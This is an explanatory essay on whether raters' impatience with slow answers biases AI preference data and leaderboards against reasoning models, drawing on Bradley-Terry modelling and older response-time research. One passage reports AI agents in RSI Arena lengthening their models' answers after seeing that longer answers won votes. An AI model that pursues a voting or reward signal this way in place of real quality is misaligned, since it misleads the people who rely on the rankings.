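# Does rater impatience bias AI preference data against slow, careful reasoning?

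## Where waiting enters a human preference label

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person chose. Companies and research groups use these labels to rank models and to train them to write more of what people pick. They treat the label as a judgment of the text. But many raters type a question and then wait while two systems write, and one system may take longer than the other. Reasoning models tend to be slower because they write out intermediate reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. If the wait makes raters less likely to choose these models' answers, the labels understate how good the answers are, and training on those labels could teach a model to skip the reasoning.

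The evidence on rater impatience conflicts. People leave when answers are slow, yet several studies have found that raters judge slower answers to be as good as faster ones, or better. Knowing when raters have to wait, and how their votes become scores or training signals, helps make sense of these findings.

### From votes to scores

The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The format had hardly changed by November 2026, when Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still described two anonymous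 answers and a vote that feeds the leaderboards.

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because different models meet different opponents. The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every AI model a single number, its strength, and derives from two strengths the chance that a person picks one model over the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B, and the S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the strengths are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and that chance approaches 100% as a − b grows. Analysts fit the formula by finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

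Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a win in about 91% of votes, and a 100-point lead means a win in about 64%. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on freelance projects, uses the same scale and sets the human baseline at 1,000. Chatbot Arena at first calculated its scores with the Elo rating system itself, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because these are better suited to statistical estimation.

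At the top of a leaderboard, the gaps are often far smaller than 100 points. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared ten models trained by AI agents and a reference model from NVIDIA. Before any adjustment for style, the reference model scored 1,182 points and the best of the ten scored 1,161, a gap that implies the reference model would win about 53 of every 100 votes between them. If a model would otherwise win 50 of every 100 votes but loses 5 of those to impatience, its score drops by about 35 points. Even a modest speed effect (a change in a vote caused by an answer's timing, with its text unchanged) could therefore reverse the order of two leading models.

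The basic formula has no term for timing. If a model is regularly slow and regularly loses votes because of it, the fit assigns it a lower strength, and the leaderboard doesn't show why. One number per model is a rough summary even when nobody waits. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) compared the odds that Arena scores imply with actual votes and found that, between models of the same family, the implied odds are too close to even by about 9% on the log-odds scale. The most natural test of reasoning compares a model with a faster one from the same family, so direct votes between the two are a safer guide than their scores.

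### From votes to training

Developers usually train on preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes. Annotators rank possible answers, and developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

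The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry rule to single answers. It scores a text given its prompt, whereas a leaderboard scores a model across all prompts. Either kind of score can be converted to the other by changing units. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points. Developers gain scale because a reward model can score answers that no person has read. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its models, describes this as automating preference decisions.

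Labels also enter training more than once. Meta's team gathered new labels before each round of tuning because a reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those it has seen. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, updated their models roughly every week. A distortion in the labels could therefore recur with each batch.

Huang and colleagues ran a small version of this loop in October 2026. Each of their ten AI agents received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-adjusted gap to the reference. In the first round, the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes. Some agents then encouraged longer answers, and the median answer of the model that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508 (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). A trait that voters reward can therefore appear in the next model within days.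 Any training method can pick up length from the text of an answer, but the text doesn't show how long the rater waited for it.

### The parts of a wait

A language model writes one token at a time, and a reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer begins. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes such models as built to use more computation, and therefore take more time, before they reply.

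Latency, the time an answer takes, has parts that a rater may experience quite differently. Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. Writing pace is the number of tokens per second from then on. Together with the length of the answer they give the total:

total time = time to first token + answer length / writing pace

Suppose a system writes 50 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer takes 6 seconds. If 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning come first, the user looks at an empty space or a progress indicator for 40 seconds before the answer starts. The reasoning lengthens the time to first token but doesn't change the writing speed.

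Published latency figures can understate how long a user waits for a reasoning model's answer. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* measures the time to the first token of any kind, which for many reasoning models is part of the reasoning. Its separate measure, time to first answer token, better matches the wait of a user who can't see the reasoning. At a 2025 AI Engineer conference, the company reported that for a 500-token workload, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning stage, took a median of 4.7 seconds to complete a response, while o4-mini at its high reasoning setting took over 40 seconds. The wait also depends on how much reasoning the user asks for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has five settings, and at the low one, which begins answering soonest, Artificial Analysis measured 2.46 seconds to the first answer token.

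An answer can be slow without being carefully reasoned. A busy server delays everything it sends, and even a fast model takes a while to write a long-winded answer. Chen and colleagues also point out that hard questions draw long answers and that reasoning models are both slow and strong. A raw correlation between waiting time and votes is therefore weak evidence of how waiting itself affected the votes.

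### When the rater waits, and what the screen shows

Raters who give stored-pair labels never wait for a model, because they compare answers that a developer generated beforehand. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, pairs answers from two different models to existing prompts. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. An answer that took two minutes to generate looked the same to them as one that took two seconds. Annotators may still lose patience with a long answer, but they would be reacting to the text rather than to a wait.

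In live labeling, raters wait while the answers are generated. In early work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the company's models. At each turn, the workers saw two candidate answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In one phase, which supplied 52,000 of the helpfulness comparisons, the system typically drafted 16 answers for every one it showed and used a reward model to pick the best. Workers told Anthropic that these conversations were slower, and the company raised their pay. About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that typically pays by the task, so a slow model meant lower hourly earnings for many of these workers. It is unclear whether the delay affected their choices, and when both answers came from the same slow system, they could not choose a faster one.

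AI laboratories still collect labels from people working on their own prompts. According to Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for developers, users occasionally see two responses to their own prompt and choose between them, and Google uses this feedback to develop its products and machine learning technologies. ChatGPT has made similar requests. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the accompanying notice: "Responses may take a moment to load." The user objects mainly to unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever the request appears. Labels collected this way leave out people who won't tolerate being asked.

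There is still a good reason to ask users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that prompts are now so varied that hired annotators may not know the subject, whereas the person who wrote the prompt often does. It also distinguishes attentive users, who tend to favour the stronger model, from casual ones, who may pick either with equal probability. If waiting makes users careless, their votes could become more random, and a strong but slow model would lose part of its lead even if nobody favoured fast answers.

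How much of the difference in speed a live rater can see depends on the display.

A held-back display shows neither answer until both are complete. Copilot Arena, a comparison of code suggestions, used this display to reduce the influence of latency on preferences (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The rater waits once, for as long as the slower model takes, and cannot tell which model caused the delay. An annoyed rater may give up, but has no obvious model to blame.

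Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. When two answers stream side by side, the rater can see one start late, progress slowly or finish last. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat leaderboard that works this way. On compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, neither answer appears until both models have begun, according to Chen and colleagues. Raters there can't see which model started first, but they can still see how fast each answer progresses and when it finishes.

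Waiting affects the label most when raters can vote early. A rater may choose the first finished answer without waiting for the other, so the slower model can lose before anyone has compared the two answers. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports votes from a coding tool that deliberately allowed this so the company could measure the trade-off between speed and quality. Whether a speed effect is a bias depends on what the labels are for. The wait should count if they are meant to show which service people would rather use, but not if they are meant to show which text is better or to train a model to write it.

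### Four steps that have to hold

The claim that impatience biases preference data against slow, careful reasoning joins four statements. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. Raters feel the wait. With stored pairs there is none to feel. With live labels the answers may come quickly enough, or the rater may do something else in the meantime.
2. The wait changes the vote, or changes who votes. A rater might punish the slow answer, ignore the delay, or take it as a sign of effort and reward it. Others leave before voting. Under the Bradley-Terry model, missing votes by themselves only make a score less certain; they bias it if the people who left would have chosen differently from those who stayed.
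3. The change falls on careful reasoning. A penalty for overloaded servers or for padding is a different problem. The claim needs answers that took longer because of reasoning, were better for it, and lost votes over the delay.
4. Training picks it up. A reward model receives the prompt and the text of the answer, with no record of the time. For a speed effect to get through, slow answers must differ from fast ones in ways that show in the text, so that the reward model can mark down those traits instead. Failing that, developers would have to act on the votes by another route, for instance by choosing which version to release from its place on a leaderboard.

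## A model of a vote that includes the wait

With one more term, the Bradley-Terry formula can show how impatient raters would have to be before a careful answer lost its lead.

People can prefer an early result to a late one for many reasons. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time preference" for the wish to have a benefit sooner rather than later, and the broader term "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will arrive. Here, "impatience" similarly means only a dislike of delay itself. It doesn't include mistaking slowness for a malfunction, or losing money by waiting when paid a fixed sum per task. Raters with either of these reasons may still vote exactly as an impatient rater would.

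Economists usually study delays that haven't happened yet, but a rater who has seen two complete answers has already waited, and the vote can't change that. Impatience can still affect the vote if the wait annoyed the rater or if the rater expects to wait again. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the conversation continues from the winning answer and the interface encourages the user to switch to the winning model, so a vote is partly a choice of which model to wait for next.

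### The equation

Suppose a rater's liking for an answer depends on its quality, on the wait and on chance, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. Under the usual assumption about the chance part, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B are:

log-odds(A beats B) = a(qA − qB) − c(wA − wB)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, and one unit is worth about 174 Elo points.

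The symbol q is an answer's quality, and a is how well the rater detects it, with a equal to zero for a rater who can't tell good answers from bad ones. The symbol w is the base-2 logarithm of the total time in seconds until the answer is complete, so it rises by 1 each time the wait doubles. The symbol c is how much each doubling of the wait counts against an answer. It is positive for an impatient rater and zero for one who doesn't care about the wait.

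Transport researchers use the same kind of model for a commuter's choice between two ways of getting to work, where travel time counts against an option. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory (2016) notes in lecture slides that analysts can't infer from choices alone the scale on which people value things. The same limit applies here, because raters would cast the same votes if *a* were twice as large and every gap in quality half as large. To measure *a* separately, an analyst needs an outside measure of quality, such as correctness on questions with known answers.

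The logarithm is also an assumption. It means that an increase from 5 to 10 seconds counts against a response as much as an increase from 30 to 60. Chen and colleagues also analyse waits in logarithms and report effects per doubling. A logarithmic curve would fit badly for a rater who tolerates any wait under half a minute and then suddenly loses patience.

Some leaderboards already fit equations of this form. Scale AI adds differences in loading time, answer length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues add terms for style. The gap between two models' style-adjusted scores predicts how people would vote if the models' answers did not differ in style. Likewise, when the equation includes a timing term, the gap predicts how people would vote if the waits were equal.

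The value of c need not be the same for all raters and tasks. The standard economic model of choices over time combines every motive into a single discount rate, and Frederick and colleagues report that estimates of this rate vary enormously, even within studies. They attribute this partly to differences in how researchers elicit the rate and partly to the faulty assumption that the same motives apply equally to every choice. Someone checking a fact on a phone may mind a delay more or less than someone debugging a program would.

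### How much impatience would it take?

Suppose a careful answer would win 65% of votes against a quick one if both took equally long. The odds are 65 to 35, so the log-odds are 0.62. If the careful answer takes 30 seconds and the quick one takes 5, the careful answer takes six times as long. That is 2.58 doublings, so the wait subtracts 2.58 × c from the log-odds.

Gaps of roughly this size are common. Chen and colleagues timed the first answers in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA. The median answer took 20 seconds to complete, and the middle half took from 9.4 to 39 seconds, or about two doublings.

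| Price of a doubled wait (c) | Log-odds | Careful answer wins | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.88 | 71% | +45 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 65% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 59% | −45 |
| 0.24 | 0.00 | 50% | −108 |
| 0.25 | −0.03 | 49% | −112 |

With c at 0.10, the careful answer still wins, but its lead shrinks by about 45 Elo points. The two answers break even when c is 0.62 / 2.58, or about 0.24. At that value, raters still recognise the careful answer as better, but the wait cancels its advantage.

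The same arithmetic gives the longest time a careful answer can take before it loses its lead. Against a rival that takes 5 seconds, that limit is about six minutes if c is 0.10, but only 28 seconds if c is 0.25.

When the answers are close in quality, much less impatience is enough to erase the careful answer's lead. If it would win 52% of votes at equal waits, a c of 0.03 makes the two answers tie, and at 0.10 the careful answer wins only 46%. Such near-ties may be usual in everyday chat. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts but had limited effect on the easier ones that made up most of its data.

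A wait may also make raters hurry and read less carefully, which lowers a. If a fell by half, the log-odds in the main example would drop from 0.62 to 0.31 and the careful answer would win 58% of votes, almost the same result as with a c of 0.10. Other comparisons can distinguish the two causes. Careless reading can only move the better answer's share of votes towards 50%, whereas a dislike of waiting can push it below 50%. When two answers are equally good, careless reading has no effect, but a c of 0.10 leaves the 30-second answer with 44% of votes against the 5-second one.

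### Delays that both answers share

Only the difference between the two waits enters the equation. Suppose a held-back display shows both answers after 30 seconds. Each w is then log2(30), or 4.91, and

c(wA − wB) = c(4.91 − 4.91) = 0

whatever the value of c. The careful answer wins its 65% even among very impatient raters.

A shared delay also cancels when the answers arrive at different times, as long as it multiplies both waits by the same factor. If a congested server doubles the waits from 30 and 5 seconds to 60 and 10, each w rises by 1 and the difference stays at 2.58. Adding the same number of seconds to both waits instead shrinks the ratio between them. With 30 extra seconds each, they become 60 and 35 seconds, only 0.78 doublings apart. At a c of 0.10, the careful answer would then climb back from 59% to 63%.

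Votes from a held-back display are therefore weak evidence of how patient people are. Copilot Arena has such a display, and Chi and colleagues found that its users did not necessarily prefer faster models.

Chen and colleagues point out that a delay shared by both answers leaves the winner unchanged, although it may discourage the user from asking another question. Only the direct penalty, c, cancels out, so a long shared wait could still make raters careless or drive them away before they vote.

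### Leaving, voting early and crediting the wait

A wait can bias the result even if nobody who votes holds it against the slow model. Suppose half of all prompts are hard and half are easy. A careful model wins 70% of votes on the hard prompts and 50% on the easy ones, for 60% overall. It takes longer on hard prompts, and half the raters on those prompts leave before voting. Out of every 100 raters, 25 vote on hard prompts and 50 on easy ones. The careful model wins 17.5 votes on the hard prompts and 25 on the easy ones, or 42.5 out of 75. Its share falls to 56.7%, a loss of about 24 Elo points.

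This is selective voting, and it does damage by changing the mix of prompts. If the same number of raters had left evenly across hard and easy prompts, the careful model's share would have stayed at 60%. Departures can also help the careful model. For example, if half the raters are attentive and choose it 70% of the time, and the other half are casual and choose at random, its share is 60%. If half of the casual raters then lose patience and leave, its share rises to 63.3%.

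The votes alone don't show which of these has happened. In the example with hard and easy prompts, an analyst who knows that 25 of 100 raters left can conclude only that the careful model's share would have been between 42.5% and 67.5% if everyone had voted. The lower figure applies if all 25 would have voted against it, and the higher if all 25 would have voted for it. Chen and colleagues calculate narrower limits, called Lee bounds, for the effect of a change in how answers appear on screen. These rest on the assumption that the change makes every visitor more likely to vote, or every visitor less likely.

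Under early voting, suppose 20 of every 100 raters choose the quick answer at once and 65% of the other 80 choose the careful one. The careful answer then wins by 52 votes to 48. If 23 raters vote early, its lead is gone. Improving the careful answer would not win over the early voters, because they never read it.

Voting early also comes closest to what economists mean by impatience, because the rater can still choose between taking a good answer now and waiting for one that may be better. An early vote on Cognition's leaderboard therefore shows that the user found the first answer good enough, not that the second was worse.

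Some raters may reward a wait because they take it as a sign of effort. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and Yin, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who waited 2 seconds for answers to begin rated them less thoughtful and useful than participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Participants tended to attribute the delay to deliberation by the AI. A rater who thinks this way has a negative c, and a value of −0.10 would raise the careful answer in the main example from 65% to 71%.

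The sign of c may change with the length of the wait, because long delays sometimes frustrated Tan and Yin's participants or raised doubts about reliability. Other people may take speed as evidence of competence, as the designers of compar:IA expected. A single c combines all these reactions. Chen and colleagues note that a credit for deliberation and a penalty for waiting could cancel out, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that raters ignore time.

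### When a speed effect is a bias

Whether c should count depends on what the label is for. Economists face a similar question when people's choices change with the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the objects on offer from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting that may affect a choice but that the analyst leaves out when judging which object is better. Their examples include how the options are presented and how prominent a default is.

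To distinguish properties of an option from conditions of the act of choosing, they suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour is a property of the car. A condition of the act of choosing changes when a different person chooses.

An AI company makes this kind of choice for its users when it decides which model to release or what sort of answer to train for. If users will also wait the same 30 seconds, raters' dislike of the wait is a legitimate preference. If the company wants to know only which text is better, such as for reports that software prepares overnight, letting the rater's wait affect the label would be a bias.

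A developer training a model to write better answers has a strong reason to want labels based on the text alone. A reward model scores only text, so a vote cast on speed can only mislead it about the wording. Speed also depends on hardware and server load, which the developer can change without retraining the model. The developer can measure response time directly, ask raters only about quality, and decide afterwards how to weigh the two.

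Cognition argues that model comparisons should count the wait. It says most academic tests ignore latency and cost, which lets some models do up to ten times as much thinking as their peers for slightly better output. A programmer who waits for that thinking loses working time. Holding back the faster answer until the slower one is ready puts the fast model at a disadvantage by making it feel as slow as its rival. A note on Devin's *Arena Leaderboard*, from the same company, describes this practice as penalizing models for their speed. Cognition has a stake in this because its own fast model did well under its rules, and it acknowledges how that looks. But its main point holds, because people who use an assistant live do wait for it, and a ranking that ignores the wait may favor a model they would rather not use.

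Even so, votes are an incomplete measure of a service. Chen and colleagues argue that a leaderboard of services should count slow answers against them, but a vote between two equally slow models doesn't reflect their slowness. A negative c is also hard to defend as a preference about the service. A rater who can't check an answer may reasonably guess that more time meant more thought, but if the delay came from a busy server, the guess is wrong and the user gained nothing from waiting.

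The two purposes sometimes lead to the same ranking. When c is 0.10, the careful answer wins a majority both at equal waits (65%) and at the actual ones (59%). When c is 0.25, it wins 65% and 49%, so which model ranks first depends on the purpose of the label. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and they consider it a strength of their framework that it shows where analysts disagree. With preference labels, an analyst can see that disagreement only if someone recorded both waits. If the file contains only the votes, the analyst sees 49% and can't tell that the same raters would have given the careful answer 65% at equal waits.

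## What experiments before chatbots found about waiting

Long before chatbots, researchers studied the effects of waiting for computers in two largely separate ways. Some measured tolerance, meaning how long a delay can last before users lose their train of thought, get less done or leave. Others tested whether a delay changes how good people think the result is. Tolerance and perceived quality can differ, because a user may resent a wait and still think highly of the result.

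### Where the 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits come from

Software designers often use three limits for response time. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, a delay of up to 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, set out these limits in a 1993 book. *The Need for Speed in AI* (Nielsen, 2023) applies them to AI tools and traces them to recommendations from 1968. A web development course page, *Week 4*, reproduces Nielsen's original wording, which also credits a 1991 paper by Card and colleagues.

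Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and estimated an acceptable delay for nearly all of them. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds. The next page of a text should start to appear within 1 second, and a routine look-up should take no more than 2. A chart could take up to 10. Someone who had just written and started a short program might stay absorbed in the problem for 15 seconds. Miller drew his firmest line at 15 seconds. He thought that if a response took longer, the computer should free users to do something else and collect the answer when it suited them.

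Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, called these figures his "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them with skilled people doing real work. The laboratory data he cited measured only how well people can tell apart two intervals between clicks, not how much they mind waiting. Listeners who gave the task their full attention could distinguish 2.16 seconds from 2 seconds about three times in four. To do as well with intervals of 6 to 30 seconds, they needed a difference of roughly 10 to 15%, which is 2 to 3 seconds in a 20-second wait. Whether people notice a longer wait therefore depends more on the ratio between the two waits than on the difference in seconds, which gives some support to counting waits in doublings.

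In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, objects that neither Miller nor Nielsen ran an experiment to establish the limits. Dubuc cites a 2017 test in which 20 students began to notice a lag in mouse-based tasks at 65 milliseconds on average, with individual thresholds from 34 to 137 milliseconds. Another writer, replying on the same site, Web Performance Calendar, takes this result as support for the 0.1-second limit, since Nielsen had only called it "about the limit". The 0.1-second limit therefore has some experimental support, at least as an order of magnitude. The 10-second limit, which matters far more for language models, is still a rule of thumb.

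Miller expected mental efficiency to drop suddenly at certain points as delays grew, because people eventually turn to something else. After that, a ten-second response may be no better for them than one that takes a minute. If raters behave this way, doubling the wait might lose an answer many votes around the point where their attention drifts, but almost none beyond it.

Miller also expected patience to depend on the task. He raised the limit for a look-up from 2 seconds to between 7 and 10 if the user recognised that the computer had to search several places. He thought people would wait longer for a program that had taken them longer to write. He also suspected that long interruptions would make users experiment less before settling for a result, which is close to what a rater does when voting for the first finished answer. These were hypotheses too, but later experiments tested some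 of them.

### Slow pages and slow searches

According to Chen and colleagues' summary of experiments on web pages, Galletta and colleagues (2004) found that longer page delays worsened users' performance, attitudes and intentions. Nah (2004) found that web users tolerate only short waits. Arapakis and colleagues (2014) found that people interact differently with search results that load slowly, and Kohavi and colleagues (2014) reported that online experiments repeatedly showed that speed affected engagement.

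Even short delays can affect how people use software. Tan and colleagues, who ran the chatbot experiment with waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, describe an earlier study in which researchers added 500 milliseconds to every action in a tool for exploring data. With the delay, participants looked at less of the data and drew less insight from it.

But faster responses are not better for every purpose. Other experiments in the same review suggest that waits of about 2 seconds can raise arousal and make people less accurate, while waits of 8 or 9 seconds increase strain and frustration. In a 2011 review of research on acceptable response times, Dabrowski and Munson sorted tasks by how much delay they allow. Dragging or scrolling needs a response in under 200 milliseconds. A conversational exchange allows modest pauses, which can feel like ordinary turn-taking. Users also give fast systems many small,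 exploratory commands, and give slower systems fewer, more deliberate ones.

Nearly all of this work measured what people did or how satisfied they were, and someone can dislike a slow site without thinking its information is worse. A search study that Tan and colleagues describe comes closer to isolating the effect of speed, because the content was the same. Users noticed delays above roughly 1 second and preferred to click on the page that loaded faster. But this preference does not show that they rated the same results as less relevant when they came late.

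### Showing the work during a wait

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that people can value a slow service more. The labor illusion is the idea that a service seems more valuable when customers can see it working for them, even if the display is only for show.

In their first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a simulated travel site, and all received the same list of flights. Some got it at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or a progress bar with a running display of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Participants then rated the service on a 7-point scale that combined quality, desire to use it, willingness to pay and expected approval by others. The average rating was 5.36 with the running display and 4.96 with the progress bar alone, a difference of about half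 a standard deviation. This increase came from the display rather than from longer waits, since ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

The second experiment is the most relevant to voting because each of its 118 participants tried two sites and chose between them. One site returned its results immediately, and the other took 30 or 60 seconds to return the same results.

| What people saw while waiting | Chose the slow site, 30 seconds | Chose the slow site, 60 seconds |
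|---|---|---|
| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |
| Visible search | 62% | 63% |

On the Elo scale, a share of 23% is a deficit of about 210 points and a share of 63% is a lead of about 92. The same 60-second wait therefore counted heavily against one service and in favour of the other. Each group had only about 30 people, and the fall from 42% to 23% could be chance, since Buell and Norton's regression found no significant effect of the length of the wait. The evidence for a difference between the two displays is much stronger. However, participants were choosing a service to use, and both sites offered identical flights, so we can infer little from their choices about how the display would affect a comparison of two results that differ.

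Buell and Norton then looked for the reason in a third experiment, with 143 people. A 30-second wait with a progress bar lowered the average rating from 4.76 for instant results to 3.82. When people could watch the search, the average was 5.13. Another group saw a list of about 100 sites before the same wait, but no running display. They believed the service had searched 53 sites on average, compared with 28 among those who watched the search, yet they rated it lower, at 4.49. The amount of work people believed the service had done therefore can't explain the result. The data better fit the explanation that people who see the work perceive more effort, feel grateful for it and value the service more.

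A fourth experiment varied whether the site searched 3 sources or 36, while keeping the wait at 30 seconds and the best flight the same. Showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, and the number of sources had no significant effect. How much showing the search helps is less certain than whether it helps, since the gain was about 0.4 points in this experiment and the first but 1.3 points in the third.

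### Visible work can count against a poor result

Buell and Norton's fifth experiment varied the quality of the result. They asked 280 people to use a simulated dating site. Everyone got a profile with the same high compatibility score, but other people had rated the photograph as attractive, average or unattractive. Below are the average ratings of the service for the attractive and unattractive photographs, with the gap between them.

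| How the match arrived | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.34 | 3.24 | 0.10 |
| After 15 seconds, progress bar | 3.05 | 3.23 | −0.18 |
| After 15 seconds, visible search | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.59 |
| After 30 seconds, progress bar | 3.11 | 2.58 | 0.53 |
| After 30 seconds, visible search | 3.42 | 2.10 | 1.32 |

The photograph made almost no difference to the rating when the match came at once, but it made a difference of more than a point after a visible search. People gave the service credit for visible effort when it succeeded and punished it when the effort failed. In the voting equation, this looks more like a rise in a, the weight that quality carries in the choice, than a change in c. A model that visibly works at its answer could therefore gain votes if the answer is good and lose them if it is bad.

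The experiment had only 280 people for fifteen conditions, so the individual averages are uncertain. The rise from 3.34 to 4.06 for the attractive photo was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), but the drop from 3.24 to 2.47 for the unattractive one was. Buell and Norton's evidence that a visible wait can beat an instant result rests mainly on the choices in the second experiment.

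### Time as a sign of effort

A person can also learn how long something took without waiting for it. Kruger and colleagues (2004) asked participants to judge two paintings by the same artist. They told one group that the first painting had taken 18 hours and the second 4 hours, and told another group the reverse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports that participants judged the painting they were told had taken longer to be better. Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic, meaning that people use the effort behind something as a shortcut for judging its quality.

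Efendić and colleagues tested whether the shortcut extends to computers. In seven studies with 1,928 people, they described predictions as fast or slow and asked participants how accurate the predictions were likely to be. Some participants believed a colleague had made the predictions, and others believed a statistical algorithm had. In the first study, on students' academic success, participants learned only how quickly a prediction had come, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", without seeing the prediction itself.

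In the third study, which had 486 participants and concerned sales forecasts, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when they came from the colleague, but slightly less accurate when they came from the algorithm. The colleague's average rating rose from 3.34 out of 7 for fast predictions to 4.85 for slow ones, while the algorithm's fell from 4.91 to 4.69. The standardised effect (the average difference divided by the spread of the differences) was 0.85 for the colleague and 0.14 for the algorithm, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The question included the word "delayed" or "quick", which may have hinted at the expected answer, but other studies in the series found similar penalties for algorithms without that wording.

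Participants thought slow predictions had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm made them. But 81% considered forecasting sales difficult for a person, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. Participants expected more accuracy when they thought a colleague had made more effort, but saw no such connection for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness in an algorithm as a sign of a bug, but they left this idea for future work.

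In the last study, 200 participants saw 12 football predictions from an algorithm, each with a stated response time of either 0.9 to 2.9 seconds (fast) or 10.9 to 12.9 seconds (slow). Participants picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for each that proved correct. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5%) were fast, compared with the half or so expected if participants had ignored speed.

This permits a rough comparison with the voting equation. The slow predictions took about 6.3 times as long, or 2.65 doublings. If each pick is treated as a choice between a fast and a slow prediction of equal quality, the price of a doubled wait is

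c = ln(63.5 / 36.5) / 2.65 ≈ 0.21

A c of this size would matter on a leaderboard, because in the earlier example a c of 0.24 was enough to cancel a careful answer's 65% win rate. However, nobody in these studies waited 11 seconds for a slow prediction. Participants read a number and inferred quality from it, so the speed effect does not measure impatience.

The effect also varied with the setting. British participants, who knew the league better, chose fast predictions 59.3% of the time, and Americans 67.6%. In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues described the source of the predictions as having average expertise, and people then rated slow predictions as more accurate even when they came from an algorithm. Their earlier result for algorithms was thus reversed after a modest change in the description.

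### Slow advice and better judgment

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that people who used an algorithm's advice while making their own judgments were better at telling good advice from bad when the algorithm was slow. The title is easy to misread as a claim that people rated the slow algorithm as more accurate.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis (Park, 2020), describes experiments in which participants did simple visual recognition tasks, online or in person. Each participant worked with an algorithm at only one speed. Those with a slower algorithm followed it more if it was good and somewhat less if it was bad. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

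As with the dating site, people gave quality more weight in the slower version. An impatient rater who reads carelessly would instead treat good and bad answers more alike. The difference may come from what people could do during the delay. Park's participants had the task in front of them and could form their own estimate. A rater who asks a question because they don't know the answer has less to think about while waiting, and may pick up a phone instead. A rater who can read one finished answer while waiting for the other is closer to Park's participants.

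### Why the results point in different directions

Perceived difficulty explains part of the conflict. Efendić and colleagues tested this by telling participants how much information was available for each prediction. One or two pieces made the task very difficult, and nine or ten made it easy. In two studies with 100 people each, participants rated slower predictions as more accurate when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slower predictions as less accurate in one study and no different in the other. These results pool predictions by people and by algorithms. For algorithms alone, response time had no significant effect in either study, so the evidence that people rate a slow algorithm as more accurate on a hard task is weaker than the pooled results suggest.

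Park's results partly fit this account. Efendić and colleagues mention image recognition as a task that is easy for people and hard for algorithms, and Park's tasks were visual, so a slow algorithm might have seemed suitably careful. But people would then have followed all slow algorithms more, and Park's participants followed the bad ones somewhat less.

The visible search on the travel site may have worked in a similar way, by giving people a reason for the delay instead of leaving them to guess. But Buell and Norton found that participants who waited with a progress bar reported no more uncertainty than those who watched the search, which rules out the simple explanation that the search helped by reducing uncertainty. Participants who watched the search did perceive more effort, and they were more grateful for it.

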